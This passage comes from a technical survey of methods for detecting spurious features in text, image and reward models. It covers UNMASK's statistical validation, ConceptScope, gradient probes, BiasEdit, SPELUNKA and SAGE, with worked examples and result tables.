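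Each proposal comes with a line of Python that returns true or false for any sentence pair. For example, one line returns true when the second sentence has more than 1.5 times as many words as the first. The same line can then count matching examples, check whether an edit has removed the pattern, and sort the training data into groups.

Code also lets readers see what an item tests, which is not always what its description suggests. A rule described as "contradictory absolute terms" is true whenever exactly one of the two sentences contains "never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere", even if the other sentence contains nothing contradictory. Another rule, for film reviews, is supposed to find "favorite" near a negation, but it counts the letters "no" anywhere in the review as a negation, even inside "know". Both rules remained after a stage in which a second language model, Qwen3-32B, compared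 the code with the description and sent faulty code back to GPT-4o for repair.

The table shows how many items remained after each stage.

| Stage | MNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals from GPT-4o | 625 | 1,695 |
| After merging similar descriptions | 395 | 506 |
| After checking and repairing the code | 301 | 418 |
| After merging similar rules that are true of mostly the same examples | 172 | 223 |
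| After testing for association and selecting the best | 10 | 10 |
| BERT relies on | 9 | 10 |
| RoBERTa relies on | 6 | 10 |

Ravuru and Srivastava decided in advance to keep only the ten highest-scoring of the 172 rules, so some of the other 162 may also be real associations.

### Testing for association

The main measure of association is the odds ratio. Suppose a rule is true of 250 out of 1,500 sentence pairs, with these invented counts:

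| | Contradiction | Other label |
|---|---|---|
| Rule true | 150 | 100 |
| Rule false | 350 | 900 |

When the rule is true, the odds of a contradiction are 150 to 100, or 1.5. When it is false, they are 350 to 900, or about 0.39. The odds ratio is

(150 / 100) / (350 / 900) ≈ 3.86

An odds ratio of 1 would mean no association. The rule's precision, the share of pairs matching the rule that are contradictions, is 150 / 250 = 60%. Its coverage, the share of contradictions that match the rule, is 150 / 500 = 30%.

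Fisher's exact test then gives the probability of a table at least this lopsided if the rule and the label had nothing to do with each other. With 172 rules and three labels there are 516 such tests, and at the usual 5% threshold about 26 would pass by luck even if no association were real. UNMASK therefore uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which aims to keep false discoveries to 5% of the associations it accepts. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which

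p₍ₖ₎ ≤ 0.05 × k / m

and accepts the first k. If only one of the 516 associations passed, its p-value would have to be below about 0.0001.

Ravuru and Srivastava test each rule on 70% of the examples and again on the other 30%, and keep it only if its odds ratio is at least 1.5 both times. They also drop rules that cover more than 90% of a label's examples, since these may be part of what the label means, and rules with precision below 35%. They score the remaining rules by weighting coverage, precision and the logarithm of the odds ratio equally.

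Of the ten winners on MNLI, three are versions of word overlap, which goes with entailment, and six are patterns of negation or absolute words, which go with contradiction. The tenth is the rule about long second sentences, which goes with the neutral label. Researchers had already documented the overlap and negation cues, so the pipeline can recover known cues without being given them. This is weaker evidence for showing examples, however, because MNLI is famous and GPT-4o's training data may have included discussions of its flaws.

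The rule with the highest odds ratio, 10.01, requires "always", "all" or "every" in the first sentence and "never", "none" or "no" in the second. Its precision was 83% and its coverage 1.0%. In a validation set of about 1,500 pairs, that is roughly six pairs, five of them contradictions. The scoring formula ranked this rule first, even though its odds ratio would have been about 4 if one of those five pairs had carried another label.

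### Testing for reliance

Before making any edits, UNMASK runs a check that takes less work. It uses examples where the rule is true but the correct label differs from the one associated with the rule, to test whether the classifier still predicts the associated label unusually often. All ten rules passed this check for both BERT and RoBERTa.

The main test of reliance then works like this:

1. GPT-4o rewrites an example to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label the same.
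2. The rule's own code confirms that the pattern has gone.
3. Qwen3-32B labels the new version without seeing the intended answer. If its label is wrong, GPT-4o tries again with feedback.
4. The classifier scores both versions, and the researchers record the change in the probability of the associated label.

A classifier counts as relying on the pattern if this probability falls by more than 3 percentage points on average and a paired t-test gives a p-value below 0.01. Here are five of the ten rules, with BERT's average fall:

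| Pattern | Odds ratio | Examples tested | Fall in BERT's probability | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | 3.49 | 106 | 15.0 points | Relies | Relies |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long | 3.26 | 93 | 11.1 points | Relies | Relies |
| Negation in the second sentence | 2.86 | 421 | 7.9 points | Relies | Relies |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are", then "no" or "none" | 5.39 | 78 | 6.8 points | Relies | Not shown |
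| "Always", "all" or "every", then "never", "none" or "no" | 10.01 | 27 | 7.4 points | Not shown | Not shown |

The last row leaves it unclear whether either model uses the pattern, though Ravuru and Srivastava take it as evidence that a strong association does not guarantee reliance. BERT's probability fell by more for this rule than for the one above it, which passed. This rule failed because only 27 distinct examples were available, which gave p-values of 0.11 for BERT and 0.14 for RoBERTa. Ravuru and Srivastava calculate that a test of this size would detect an effect as large as the one they observed only about a third of the time.

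The row above is better evidence for their point. With 78 examples, removing that pattern had almost no effect on RoBERTa (p = 0.91), even though the odds ratio was 5.39 and BERT relied on it. Removing two other contradiction patterns also had no significant effect on RoBERTa, but those results are less clear, with p-values of 0.10 and 0.17.

The edits are imperfect too. In one published example, a sentence claims that Nepal's temples do not take the form of a pagoda because no one knows that style. GPT-4o changed it to say that the temples "cannot" use the form because the style is "unknown". The rule for negation lists "can't" but not "cannot", so the code counted the negation as removed, though a person would probably disagree. If many edits are like this, the test understates how much a classifier relies on negation in general.

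The test can also overstate a pattern's effect. When several patterns occur in one example, GPT-4o tries to remove them all, so the fall in probability may be partly due to the others. A human reviewer checked 100 accepted edits from MNLI and CivilComments and found that 94 kept the correct label and 98 had properly removed the pattern, which is good enough to trust the large effects. A full run on MNLI costs about $10 in language model fees, so cost is a weak argument against testing.

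### How much the testing adds

Ravuru and Srivastava then compared lists from several sources on CivilComments. They used each list to divide the training comments into groups, then retrained only BERT's last layer on equal numbers of comments from each group. One alternative list came from GPT-4o without the validation stages, and another came from word statistics, which need no language model.

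The usual word statistic is pointwise mutual information, or log(P(label | word) / P(label)). In the invented table above, contradiction has a probability of 60% when the rule is true and 33% overall, so the statistic is log 1.8 ≈ 0.59. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Jaimes, 2025) multiplies this by a measure of how often the word and label occur together, so that very rare words do not dominate. Earlier researchers used word statistics to find that "nobody" goes with contradiction and "outdoors" with entailment in SNLI, an older dataset similar to MNLI.

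The results below are averages over three training runs, with standard deviations. The worst group is the lowest-scoring of 16 groups, each pairing one of two labels with one of eight demographic identities.

| Source of the list | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 59.0% ± 1.3 | 92.6% |
| Word statistics | 64.8% ± 6.9 | 90.4% |
| Word statistics, validated | 68.2% ± 0.9 | 90.5% |
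| Language model, not validated | 65.1% ± 4.2 | 89.7% |
| Full UNMASK pipeline | 71.8% ± 1.9 | 91.0% |

Without validation, the language model's list scored three points lower than validated word statistics and varied much more between runs. It did better only after its items were tested too. The full pipeline slightly exceeded the 70.1% that earlier researchers achieved with hand-labelled groups. These results are the study's best evidence for testing, and they suggest that the tests matter at least as much as the source of the items.

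Most of the benefit seems to come from testing for association. In a stricter version of the reliance test, which removes one pattern at a time, BERT failed on one of the ten rules. Dropping that rule raised worst-group accuracy from 70.7% to 71.8%, a gain smaller than the variation between runs. Dropping it made no real difference for RoBERTa.

The ranking changed with a different correction method. A product of experts trains a small model on the listed features alone, so that the main model learns what those features do not explain. With this method, plain word statistics reached 69.3% in the worst group and UNMASK reached 66.0%. For all eight identities, UNMASK was more accurate than the average of the three simpler lists on harmless comments and less accurate on toxic ones. Averaged over the 16 groups, the two were within half a point of each other, so the choice depends on whether it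 is worse to flag harmless comments or miss toxic ones.

On MNLI, the researchers tested the lists with HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed so that word overlap often gives the wrong answer. Accuracy rose from 52.4% without correction to about 60.5% with each of the three simpler lists and 63.8% with UNMASK. But they trained the simpler versions only once, and UNMASK's score had a standard deviation of 4.1 points, so its lead on HANS may be due to chance.

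### Sentiment words and insults

An item can pass the tests without being spurious. Ravuru and Srivastava also ran UNMASK on IMDB and SST-2, two collections of film-review text labelled positive or negative. The items that survived validation were ordinary sentiment words, such as "stupid" and "crap" for negative reviews and "superb" and "excellent" for positive ones. These are core features, which GPT-4o proposed even though it was asked for patterns that the task does not need. The association tests could not detect the mistake because the associations are real. The average odds ratio was about 5 in both collections.

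*Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (Wang and Culotta, 2020) gives an example of a truly spurious item. The word "Spielberg" is correlated with positive reviews but does not express a positive opinion. None of the top ten items in either collection was of this kind.

The reliance test rejected the sentiment words. Eight items on IMDB and five on SST-2 had enough examples to test, and BERT did not measurably rely on any of them. Removing them lowered the probability of the associated label by 0.67 points on IMDB and 0.26 on SST-2. Ravuru and Srivastava present this as proof that the test filters out bad items.

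The test gave the right result, but it cannot recognise a core feature. It removes a few listed words while keeping the review's overall sentiment, and IMDB reviews average 231 words, so plenty of other evidence remains. A classifier that depended heavily on a core feature would fail the test. The experiment also covers only one model and one training run.

Correcting for the sentiment words despite the reliance test did varying amounts of damage. Retraining the last layer barely changed the classifier's accuracy on IMDB but lowered its accuracy on tweets from 79.0% to 75.3%. A harsher method, which erases the listed features from BERT's internal representation, cut accuracy on IMDB from 92.1% to 72.2%. Like RoboShot, this method can do serious harm when a core feature is listed as spurious.

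In CivilComments, UNMASK listed derogatory terms such as "idiot" and "stupid" as spurious. Removing them had the largest effect of all ten rules, lowering the probability of the toxic label by 67 points for BERT and 66 for RoBERTa. But insulting someone is a large part of what makes a comment toxic, so the classifiers have good reason to rely on these terms.

The result is still useful. The edited comments were supposed to remain toxic, so a fall this large suggests that the classifiers recognise toxicity mainly by its vocabulary and may miss abuse that is phrased more politely. The remedy would be to teach them other signs of toxicity without making them ignore insults.

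Other items on the same list are much better candidates for removal. Deleting religious words lowered BERT's predicted probability of toxicity by 43 points, and deleting terms for sexual orientation lowered it by 49. GPT-4o never saw the dataset's annotations, yet the rules covered six of the eight demographic identities in them, missing only "male" and "female". The ten words with the highest pointwise mutual information were all insults and covered none of the eight.

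In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) study language models that make yes-or-no decisions about job applicants, loans and university admissions. They use "bias" to mean only that a property of the input systematically shifts the decision, and leave it to people to judge whether the shift is appropriate.

Their procedure resembles UNMASK's. They show a language model 30 inputs from a dataset, without the decisions, and it proposes properties that might matter. It then writes two versions of each test input, one that emphasises the property and one that removes it. The researchers use McNemar's test, which counts only inputs where the decision differs between versions, to check whether the changes run mostly in one direction. They divide the 5% significance threshold by the number of properties they test. Finally, they keep only the properties that the deciding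 model rarely mentions in its stated reasoning.

Across seven models, they found effects of gender and race, which earlier researchers had identified by hand, and of properties the manual work had not covered, including Spanish fluency, English proficiency and the formality of an applicant's writing. English proficiency may well be relevant to some jobs, so a person has to decide what to do about it. The effects were mostly small. In one case, mentioning a minority religion raised Claude Sonnet 4's rate of loan approval by 3.7 percentage points. About a third of the reported effects have a 95% confidence interval that includes zero, so some may not hold up.

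### Testing cues in images

Changing one thing in a photograph is harder than in a sentence, so SpurLens, the system of Hosseini and colleagues, compares existing photographs with and without a given cue. It proposes cues from class names rather than examples, but it does test each one. Llama-3.2 answered correctly about fire hydrants 96% of the time in street scenes and 83% in unusual places such as a warehouse. A feeder was the strongest cue for making another chatbot, LLaVA, report a bird that wasn't there.

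The object detector that looks for the cues can make mistakes, so the researchers asked people to check a sample of its decisions, and these people agreed with 93% on COCO and 90% on ImageNet. Ravuru and Srivastava raise the more serious objection that such comparisons measure a correlation and not the effect of the cue itself.

Another experiment by Hosseini and colleagues partly answers this. They deleted the parts of each image that showed the object and left the rest. Qwen2-VL reported the missing object in 35.3% of COCO images with the strongest cue, 15.1% of images without it, and 5.5% of completely black images. The surroundings evidently contribute a lot to false reports. But images with holes in them are unlike the chatbots' normal input, so these rates are weak evidence about ordinary use.

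*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes SAIA, which takes testing further by using the results to change the list. SAIA is an agent, a language model (here Claude 3.5 Sonnet) that can choose and run its own actions. It can look at the images a classifier scores highest, generate new images and edit existing ones. It proposes an attribute, designs experiments and revises its explanation after seeing the scores.

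Once SAIA reaches a conclusion, a separate copy of the language model writes descriptions of images that should score high or low if the conclusion is right. An image generator turns these into pictures for the classifier to score. If the scores of the two sets do not differ enough, SAIA starts another round. In one case, it first concluded that a classifier recognised teddy bears by their educational settings. The highest scores came from pictures of a child interacting with the bear, so it changed its hypothesis. Most runs ended after two to four rounds.

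Li and colleagues built 130 classifiers with known flaws to check whether the answers were correct. One bird detector, for instance, gave its full score only when the bird was on a beach. SAIA's descriptions predicted the classifiers' behaviour better than those from three simpler methods, and improved over successive rounds. The advantage was moderate, however. When GPT-4 compared descriptions with the true flaw, it chose SAIA's about 60% of the time for strong flaws.

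To test combinations of cues, Li and colleagues made five classifiers that required two attributes together, such as a bench that was both wooden and on a beach. SAIA identified both attributes in four of the five cases, while a similar agent that did not check its conclusions never did. When either attribute was enough, SAIA found both in only one case out of five. The researchers suspect that it stopped looking once it had found one explanation that worked. Someone who wants a complete list of cues should therefore keep looking after a test succeeds.

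SAIA also found plausible flaws in widely used models. CLIP recognised teachers partly by classrooms and scientists partly by traditional laboratories. YOLOv8, an object detector the researchers tested for driving, relied on crosswalks to detect pedestrians, which is worrying because people also cross elsewhere.

An agent that runs experiments is still partly limited by its expectations, because a test can reject a stereotype on the list but can't add a cue that the model never proposed. SAIA did worse on classifiers with unusual demographic biases, such as one that recognised an apron more readily on a man than on a woman. Li and colleagues think the language model's existing beliefs limited which hypotheses it considered.

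### Reward models

Reward models are an important case because their mistakes can spread to other models. A reward model is in effect a classifier of which chatbot answer people would prefer, and developers use its scores to train chatbots. If it gives high scores to long or flattering answers, the chatbot learns to write them. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured five high-quality reward models and found continuing problems with length, flattery and overconfidence. They also found that the reward models favored the style of particular models and were affected by the order of answers.

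Ravuru and Srivastava ran the first half of UNMASK on RewardBench2, a collection of preferred and rejected answers for evaluating reward models. These were some of the strongest associations in each part:

| Part of RewardBench2 | Pattern | Associated with | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Request for personal information, followed by a refusal | Preferred answer | 161 |
| Safety | Apologetic words | Preferred answer | 25.5 |
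| Mathematics | An offer to help solve the problem "step by step" | Preferred answer | 22.7 |
| Focus | More than 300 words | Rejected answer | 6.39 |
| Ties | Names of Harry Potter houses | Preferred answer | 3.60 |
| Factuality | Section headings | Preferred answer | 2.83 |

They describe several of these as known biases of reward models, but they did not test any reward model here. The list shows only which patterns go with the preferred answers in the collection. Refusing to reveal personal information is often what makes an answer preferable, so that item, with its odds ratio of 161, may well be a core feature. The Harry Potter item probably reflects a few questions on that topic. In the part of the collection that tests whether a model can follow precise instructions, none of 95 candidate rules passed.

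Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, looked for biases in the reward model itself by having a language model repeatedly propose and refine candidates. They found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open-weight reward model, often wrongly preferred answers with redundant spacing or made-up content. Few people would think to name a cue like redundant spacing. The paper also reports evidence that refining proposals over several generations works better than generating many at once and keeping the best.

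He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, measured how often a language model's explanations of a reward model's scores pass a direct test. They showed GPT-4o a question with two answers, told it which one the reward model had scored higher, and asked for specific behaviours that might explain the difference. Another language model then added each behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removed it from the higher-scoring one. If the explanation is correct, adding the behaviour should raise the lower score and removing it should reduce the higher one.

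GPT-4o was shown the examples and the outcome, yet its explanations passed both tests only 35% to 38% of the time, depending on the reward model. This is a strong argument against trusting untested lists. Poor rewriting may have caused some of the failures, though, since adding a behaviour to an answer can change other things too.

The test results were then used to train smaller language models, which were rewarded for giving the kind of explanation that had passed. The training improved their explanations, but only 38% to 48% passed every test.

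From 50 pairs of answers scored by one reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, He and colleagues compiled six possible biases:

- padding an answer with repetition
- using formal or prestigious language
- restating the user's own details
- adding related topics that the user did not ask about
- sounding more decisive
- adding precise figures for uncertainty

The last item needs some care because a well-founded confidence range makes an answer better, but a made-up one is an easy way to sound credible. As with the insults on CivilComments, showing that the feature changes the score does not settle whether the score should depend on it.

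They also checked whether such lists help improve reward models. They added the listed behaviours to rejected answers and trained the reward models to keep preferring the better answer. As a control, they trained other copies on the same amount of ordinary preference data. The table gives accuracy on two tests of resistance to superficial features.

| Reward model | Test | Before | Ordinary data | Data based on the list |
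|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | RewardHackBench | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| FsfairX | JudgeBiasBench | 62.6% | 65.1% | 70.4% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | RewardHackBench | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | JudgeBiasBench | 69.0% | 70.1% | 74.5% |
| Skywork-V2-1.7B | RewardHackBench | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% |
| Skywork-V2-1.7B | JudgeBiasBench | 75.8% | 76.4% | 76.6% |

On RewardHackBench, ordinary data accounted for more than half of the improvement in every case. The list made a larger difference on JudgeBiasBench for the first two models, adding four to six points beyond the control. It added almost nothing for Skywork, which was already the most resistant. The three models' general ability to judge answers each changed by less than two points, so acting on the lists did little harm.

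## The case for finding cues without asking a language model

A language model can only propose cues that people have written about or that it detects in the examples it sees, and it has to put them into words. A classifier learns from every image in the training set and can use any pattern that predicts the label, even one nobody has a word for. Some researchers therefore look for cues directly in the dataset or the classifier and consider asking a language model an unnecessary step.

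Their best evidence comes from cues that people can't see. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied the faint traces that JPEG compression and camera settings leave in an image's pixels. These traces are associated with what the image shows. In a large collection of captioned web images, for example, football pictures tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land.

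To test whether networks exploit such associations, they recompressed ImageNet so that each class tended to have its own JPEG setting. The stronger they made this association, the more the compression interfered with the network's object recognition. The network also became better at detecting other traces, such as the camera's make. Only the stronger associations noticeably reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs, and the natural association in ImageNet is weak (0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1).

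Medical images may contain more worrying examples. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) cites research in which networks predicted patients' race from images where experts could see no sign of it.

### ConceptScope: counting visual concepts

Choi and Lim (2025), in *ConceptScope*, use a sparse autoencoder to look for cues in the dataset. This network rewrites an embedding as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. They trained it on CLIP's embeddings of ImageNet images, without class labels. Each useful entry responds to one recurring visual pattern, such as sand or knitted fabric. They kept 3,103 of the 32,768 entries, dropping those that never responded strongly or responded to too many images.

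ConceptScope then has to separate core features from everything else. It hides the part of the image where a concept appears and measures how much CLIP's similarity to the class name falls. It also hides everything except that part and measures how much similarity remains. For one class, these measurements give

N = average of (similarity of the whole image / similarity without the concept)

S = average of (similarity of the concept alone / similarity of the whole image)

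and the concept's score is (N + S) / 2. In an example with a freight car, hiding the train reduced the similarity from 0.25 to 0.20, while keeping only the train raised it to 0.27. The score is (1.25 + 1.08) / 2, or about 1.17, which makes the train a core feature. Hiding the railway tracks or the graffiti hardly mattered, so ConceptScope classed them as context. A context concept counts as a bias if its average strength in the class is at least one standard deviation above the mean for that class's context concepts.

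ConceptScope found that about 75% of ImageNet's pictures of leatherback sea turtles show a beach and only 15% are underwater. It also found that mannequins often appear with necklaces and that, in another dataset, ice rinks are associated with New York City. Few people would have guessed the association with New York from the class name.

Choi and Lim measured performance with *precision at 10*. For each candidate cue, they took the ten test images that the method associated with it most strongly and counted how many showed the true cue, so seven images would give 70%. They compared ConceptScope with three earlier methods, DOMINO, FACTS and ViG-Bias, which train a classifier and look for patterns in its mistakes. NICO++ contains objects in different settings, and the numbers after its name give the strength of the association between each class and one setting in the training data.

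| Dataset | ConceptScope | ViG-Bias | FACTS | DOMINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90.0% |
| CelebA | 100% | 100% | 100% | 87.0% |
| NICO++ (75) | 72.9% | 60.0% | 55.0% | 24.0% |
| NICO++ (90) | 73.1% | 66.7% | 60.8% | 24.0% |
| NICO++ (95) | 74.0% | 65.0% | 61.0% | 24.0% |

Waterbirds and CelebA are evidently too easy to separate the best methods, but the lead on NICO++ is substantial. However, precision at 10 does not count false alarms, so a method could score 100% and still report many harmless concepts as biases. That may well happen here, because the rule for identifying a bias compares a concept with other concepts in the same class, not with its own frequency in other classes.

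A second experiment bears on whether words lose information. Choi and Lim tried to detect known attributes, such as textures and emotions, from either the dictionary entries or written captions. The entries scored 0.72 on F1, a measure that combines precision with the share of true cases found, and the better captioning model scored 0.58. Captions often described a dotted pattern only as a "pattern". But Choi and Lim used labelled examples to choose the best entry and threshold for each attribute and did nothing similar for the captions, so the gap probably overstates the entries' advantage.

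Using CLIP to decide which features are core is also somewhat circular, since CLIP has spurious associations of its own. Choi and Lim checked this by pasting albatrosses onto ocean and forest backgrounds. CLIP scored the ocean pictures higher, but the score for "seabird" stayed well above the score for "ocean" on both backgrounds. This is reassuring, though the test covered only one kind of bird.

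The dictionary itself can be unreliable. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, note that a dictionary may split one concept across several entries and may merge concepts that often occur together. Merging is a particular danger here because a spurious feature, by definition, often occurs with the class. They also tested pairs of images that differed in one attribute, such as a bird's belly changing from plain to striped. Larger dictionaries matched human annotations better but tended to respond less reliably to these changes.

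### Gradient probes: learning from the classifier's mistakes

ConceptScope finds associations in data, which a given classifier may or may not use. Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, start from the classifier. Their method needs ordinary class labels for a set of held-out images, but no labels for the cue and no retraining:

1. Take the images that the classifier assigns to a class, cut them into patches and record the activations in a late layer.
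2. Use non-negative matrix factorisation to approximate each set of activations as a sum of a few concepts (ten for Waterbirds), with no negative amounts.
3. For each image the classifier gets wrong, change the activations slightly in the direction that reduces the error: a′ = a − d∇L, where L is the classifier's loss and d is the step size.
4. See which concepts this change adds or removes.

Suppose the classifier fails to recognise a waterbird on land. The bird is in the picture, so the missing evidence is probably water, and the correction should add it. If the classifier mistakes a landbird on water for a waterbird, the correction should remove the water. The score of a concept is

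(net share of missed images where it is added + net share of false alarms where it is removed) / 2

In an invented example, if the correction adds "sea" to 80% of missed waterbirds and removes it from 60% of false alarms, the score is 0.70. Vitry and colleagues treat anything that scores above 0.55 as a spurious feature.

The method found the background cue in Waterbirds, and a separate labelling model described one landbird cue as "bamboo". This is more specific than the "land background" that a language model would typically list, and it is accurate, since many of the land pictures show bamboo forest. Removing the high-scoring concepts from the activations raised worst-group accuracy from 45.9% to 63.8%, while removing the same number of random concepts gave 43.7%. The test was not completely blind, because the researchers chose the threshold partly using Waterbirds' known backgrounds.

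With the same settings, the method raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 43.4% to 53.8%. Removing random concepts gave 45.4%, but the standard error was 17.9 points, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from choosing the right concepts. The method found the shape and length of hair, which partly indicate gender, rather than gender itself, perhaps because small patches cannot capture something spread over the whole face.

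The reasoning behind the score can also fail. If a classifier misses a waterbird because leaves hide most of it, the correction should add the bird, which is a core feature.

### BiasEdit and SPELUNKA: words first, statistics afterwards

A model can supply candidate keywords while statistics determine which ones to treat as spurious. In *BiasEdit*, Seo, Park and colleagues (2026) have a vision-language model, which takes images and produces text, list keywords for every training image. For each class, the method keeps a keyword only if the class is more common among images with that keyword than in the whole dataset. From these, it selects as the cue the keyword with the highest mutual information, H(class) − H(class | keyword). H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so mutual information is how much the keyword reduces uncertainty about the class.

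An invented example with 500 young and 500 old faces shows why the second condition matters:

| Keyword | Young faces | Old faces | Share young | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "woman" | 450 | 50 | 90% | 0.531 bits |
| "snacks" | 5 | 0 | 100% | 0.005 bits |

On the real face dataset, BFFHQ, using only the first condition gave "snacks" for young faces and "brazil" for old ones. "Snacks" applies to only five images, all of young faces. Using only mutual information gave "man" for both classes, because it must give the same word for both when there are only two. Using both conditions gave "woman" for young faces and "man" for old ones. On Waterbirds, the two conditions together gave "forest" for landbirds and "water" for waterbirds.

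An image editor then creates the missing combinations, such as young men, to balance the training data. When every training image had followed the spurious pattern, this balancing raised accuracy on mismatched Waterbirds images from 21.7% to 58.3%. The result is impressive because such a dataset contains no counterexamples. B2T, an earlier method that looks for keywords among a classifier's mistakes, failed to find the gender cue in BFFHQ under the same conditions.

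But the statistics don't separate spurious features from core ones. BiasEdit removes only the class label from the keywords. These benchmarks have such strong planted cues that the most informative keyword is usually one of them. In a dataset with weaker cues, it might well be a core feature such as "wrinkles" for old faces, much as Ravuru and Srivastava's UNMASK reported sentiment words in film reviews. Seo and colleagues also acknowledge that the subtle colour differences in one of their datasets are hard to describe in text.

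*SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, October 2026) applies a similar idea to image search, where there may be no correct labels. A captioning model describes every image, and a language model extracts the objects and descriptions from the captions. SPELUNKA then compares how often each one appears in the top search results and in the whole collection. When the researchers searched a set of faces for a "good person", smiling faces were over-represented. A photograph of a face can't show whether someone is good, so in this unusual case any association is spurious.

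In a search for "person", one model over-represented Asian women by 18.7 percentage points and Asian men by 16.9, although nobody had asked about either group. Of the 15 significant associations that could be checked on a second set of faces, 14 had the same direction, although some were much smaller.

The captioning model may have biases too, but Parent and colleagues show that these need not reverse a finding. If it mentions a feature in a share α of the images that have it and a share β of those that don't, then

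expected observed difference = (α − β) × true difference

Suppose 40% of all faces and 70% of the top results are smiling, and the captions mention a smile for 60% of smiling faces and 10% of others. Smiles will then appear in 30% of all captions and 45% of captions for the top results. The difference is half its true size, 15 percentage points instead of 30, but in the right direction. The proof assumes that the error rates are the same in the top results as elsewhere. This assumption would fail if, for example, the captioning model detected smiles more readily on the kinds of face that the search model ranks highly.

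Sixteen of SPELUNKA's features were enough to predict which images a model would rank highly, with an average AUROC of 0.93, meaning that a randomly chosen top image scored higher than a randomly chosen other image about 93% of the time. The features are therefore closely related to the ranking, but some may be good reasons for it. Parent and colleagues say that SPELUNKA does not assess relevance or harm and cannot replace human judgement.

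### SAGE: correcting a classifier without naming the cue

*SAGE* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) doesn't use a list of spurious features. It fills 80 sentence templates, such as "a photo of a …", with the class names. For each image, it uses the template with the largest gap between the highest and lowest class scores. The idea is that a template affected by spurious features gives the classes similar scores, while a good template separates them.

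The table shows worst-group accuracy averaged over five models similar to CLIP, with RoboShot as a comparison.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | PACS | VLCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 36.7% | 75.3% | 75.5% | 23.0% |
| RoboShot | 41.5% | 79.5% | 78.0% | 30.1% |
| SAGE | 44.9% | 80.6% | 81.9% | 33.8% |

SAGE beat RoboShot in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. It also kept average accuracy on Waterbirds at 88.9%, compared with 71.4% for RoboShot. Choosing the template at random gave 40.1% accuracy in the worst Waterbirds group, so part of the gain over no correction came simply from using different templates.

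The theory behind SAGE is less convincing than the results, since a spurious feature can also produce a large gap. Take the landbird over water from earlier, 0.7**w** + 0.3**b**, where **w** stands for water and **b** for landbird. If a template gives "waterbird" the embedding 0.1**w** − 0.9**b** and "landbird" its opposite, the scores are −0.20 and 0.20, so the prediction is correctly "landbird". A template that mostly reflects scenery, with 0.8**w** − 0.2**b** for "waterbird" and its opposite for "landbird", gives 0.50 and −0.50. SAGE would choose this template because the gap is larger, and get the wrong answer. Ye and colleagues found that templates with larger gaps tended to have better worst-group accuracy, but they tested this only on CelebA.

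### What these methods still need

Supporters of asking a language model can reply that most of these methods can be used only once a dataset or a trained classifier exists. A language model can suggest cues from the class names alone, without any images, while ConceptScope and BiasEdit need a labelled dataset and gradient probes need the classifier's internal activations. Someone who can use a classifier only through a website could not run a gradient probe.

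Methods that find cues without asking a language model can also use language afterwards. ConceptScope uses GPT-4o to name its dictionary entries, for a total of about $7, but doesn't use the names to sort them. Its test for core features compares images with the class name, so it still depends on what CLIP learned from captions.

The harder problem is deciding whether a feature is spurious. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) defines a spurious feature, in terms a program can apply, as one that the model relies on but that rarely occurs with the class in an unbiased environment. The paper uses this definition to search the connections between concepts inside an image classifier, with freight cars and hummingbirds as examples. But somebody has to decide what counts as unbiased. For example, if divers took all the turtle photographs in a collection, the beach would look spurious and the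 sea essential.

The approaches have different blind spots:

| Approach | What it needs | Cues it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Class-name request (RoboShot, PRISM) | Class names | Accidents of one dataset, such as a copyright tag |
| Language model shown examples (UNMASK) | Examples, plus labels and a classifier for testing | Patterns that are rare in the examples or hard to write as a rule |
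| ConceptScope | Labelled images and an image encoder | Features the encoder does not represent, or that merge with the class |
| Gradient probes | The classifier's activations and enough labelled mistakes | Cues spread across the image, or that cause few errors in the held-out images |
| BiasEdit | Labelled images and a vision-language model | Details that keywords leave out, and weaker cues behind the strongest one |
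| SPELUNKA | Images, captions and the model's rankings | Details that captions leave out, and features in fewer than ten images |
| SAGE | An image and a model similar to CLIP | It names no cues |

None of these methods is likely to discover the JPEG cue. Keywords and captions would not include it. A dictionary entry might respond to compression, but a person or GPT-4o looking at its top images would probably describe the objects in them. Stojnić and colleagues found the effect because they already suspected it and had records of how the images had been processed. JPEG compression is also easy to put into words, so a language model could suggest it if asked how image files differ, though probably not if asked about birds.

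## How the wording of the request and the choice of model change the list

Researchers have asked language models for spurious features in different ways. Some use the word "spurious", some ask what usually surrounds an object, and others start a sentence and let the model finish it. The models have also ranged in ability from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-4o. Most comparisons change both the wording and the model, so when one list works better than another, it is hard to tell which change was responsible.

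### The published requests

Two more sources have requests worth comparing with those of RoboShot, PRISM and UNMASK. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) describes image classifiers that people can inspect. Such a classifier scores an image on a long list of readable concepts, such as "orange fins", and then decides from those scores alone. The researchers asked GPT-3 for these concepts. One of their requests is a good way to get spurious features, though they weren't looking for any.

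*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) describes multiple-choice tests for chatbots that accept images. One version of the instructions warns the chatbot about spurious features and tells it to describe them before answering.

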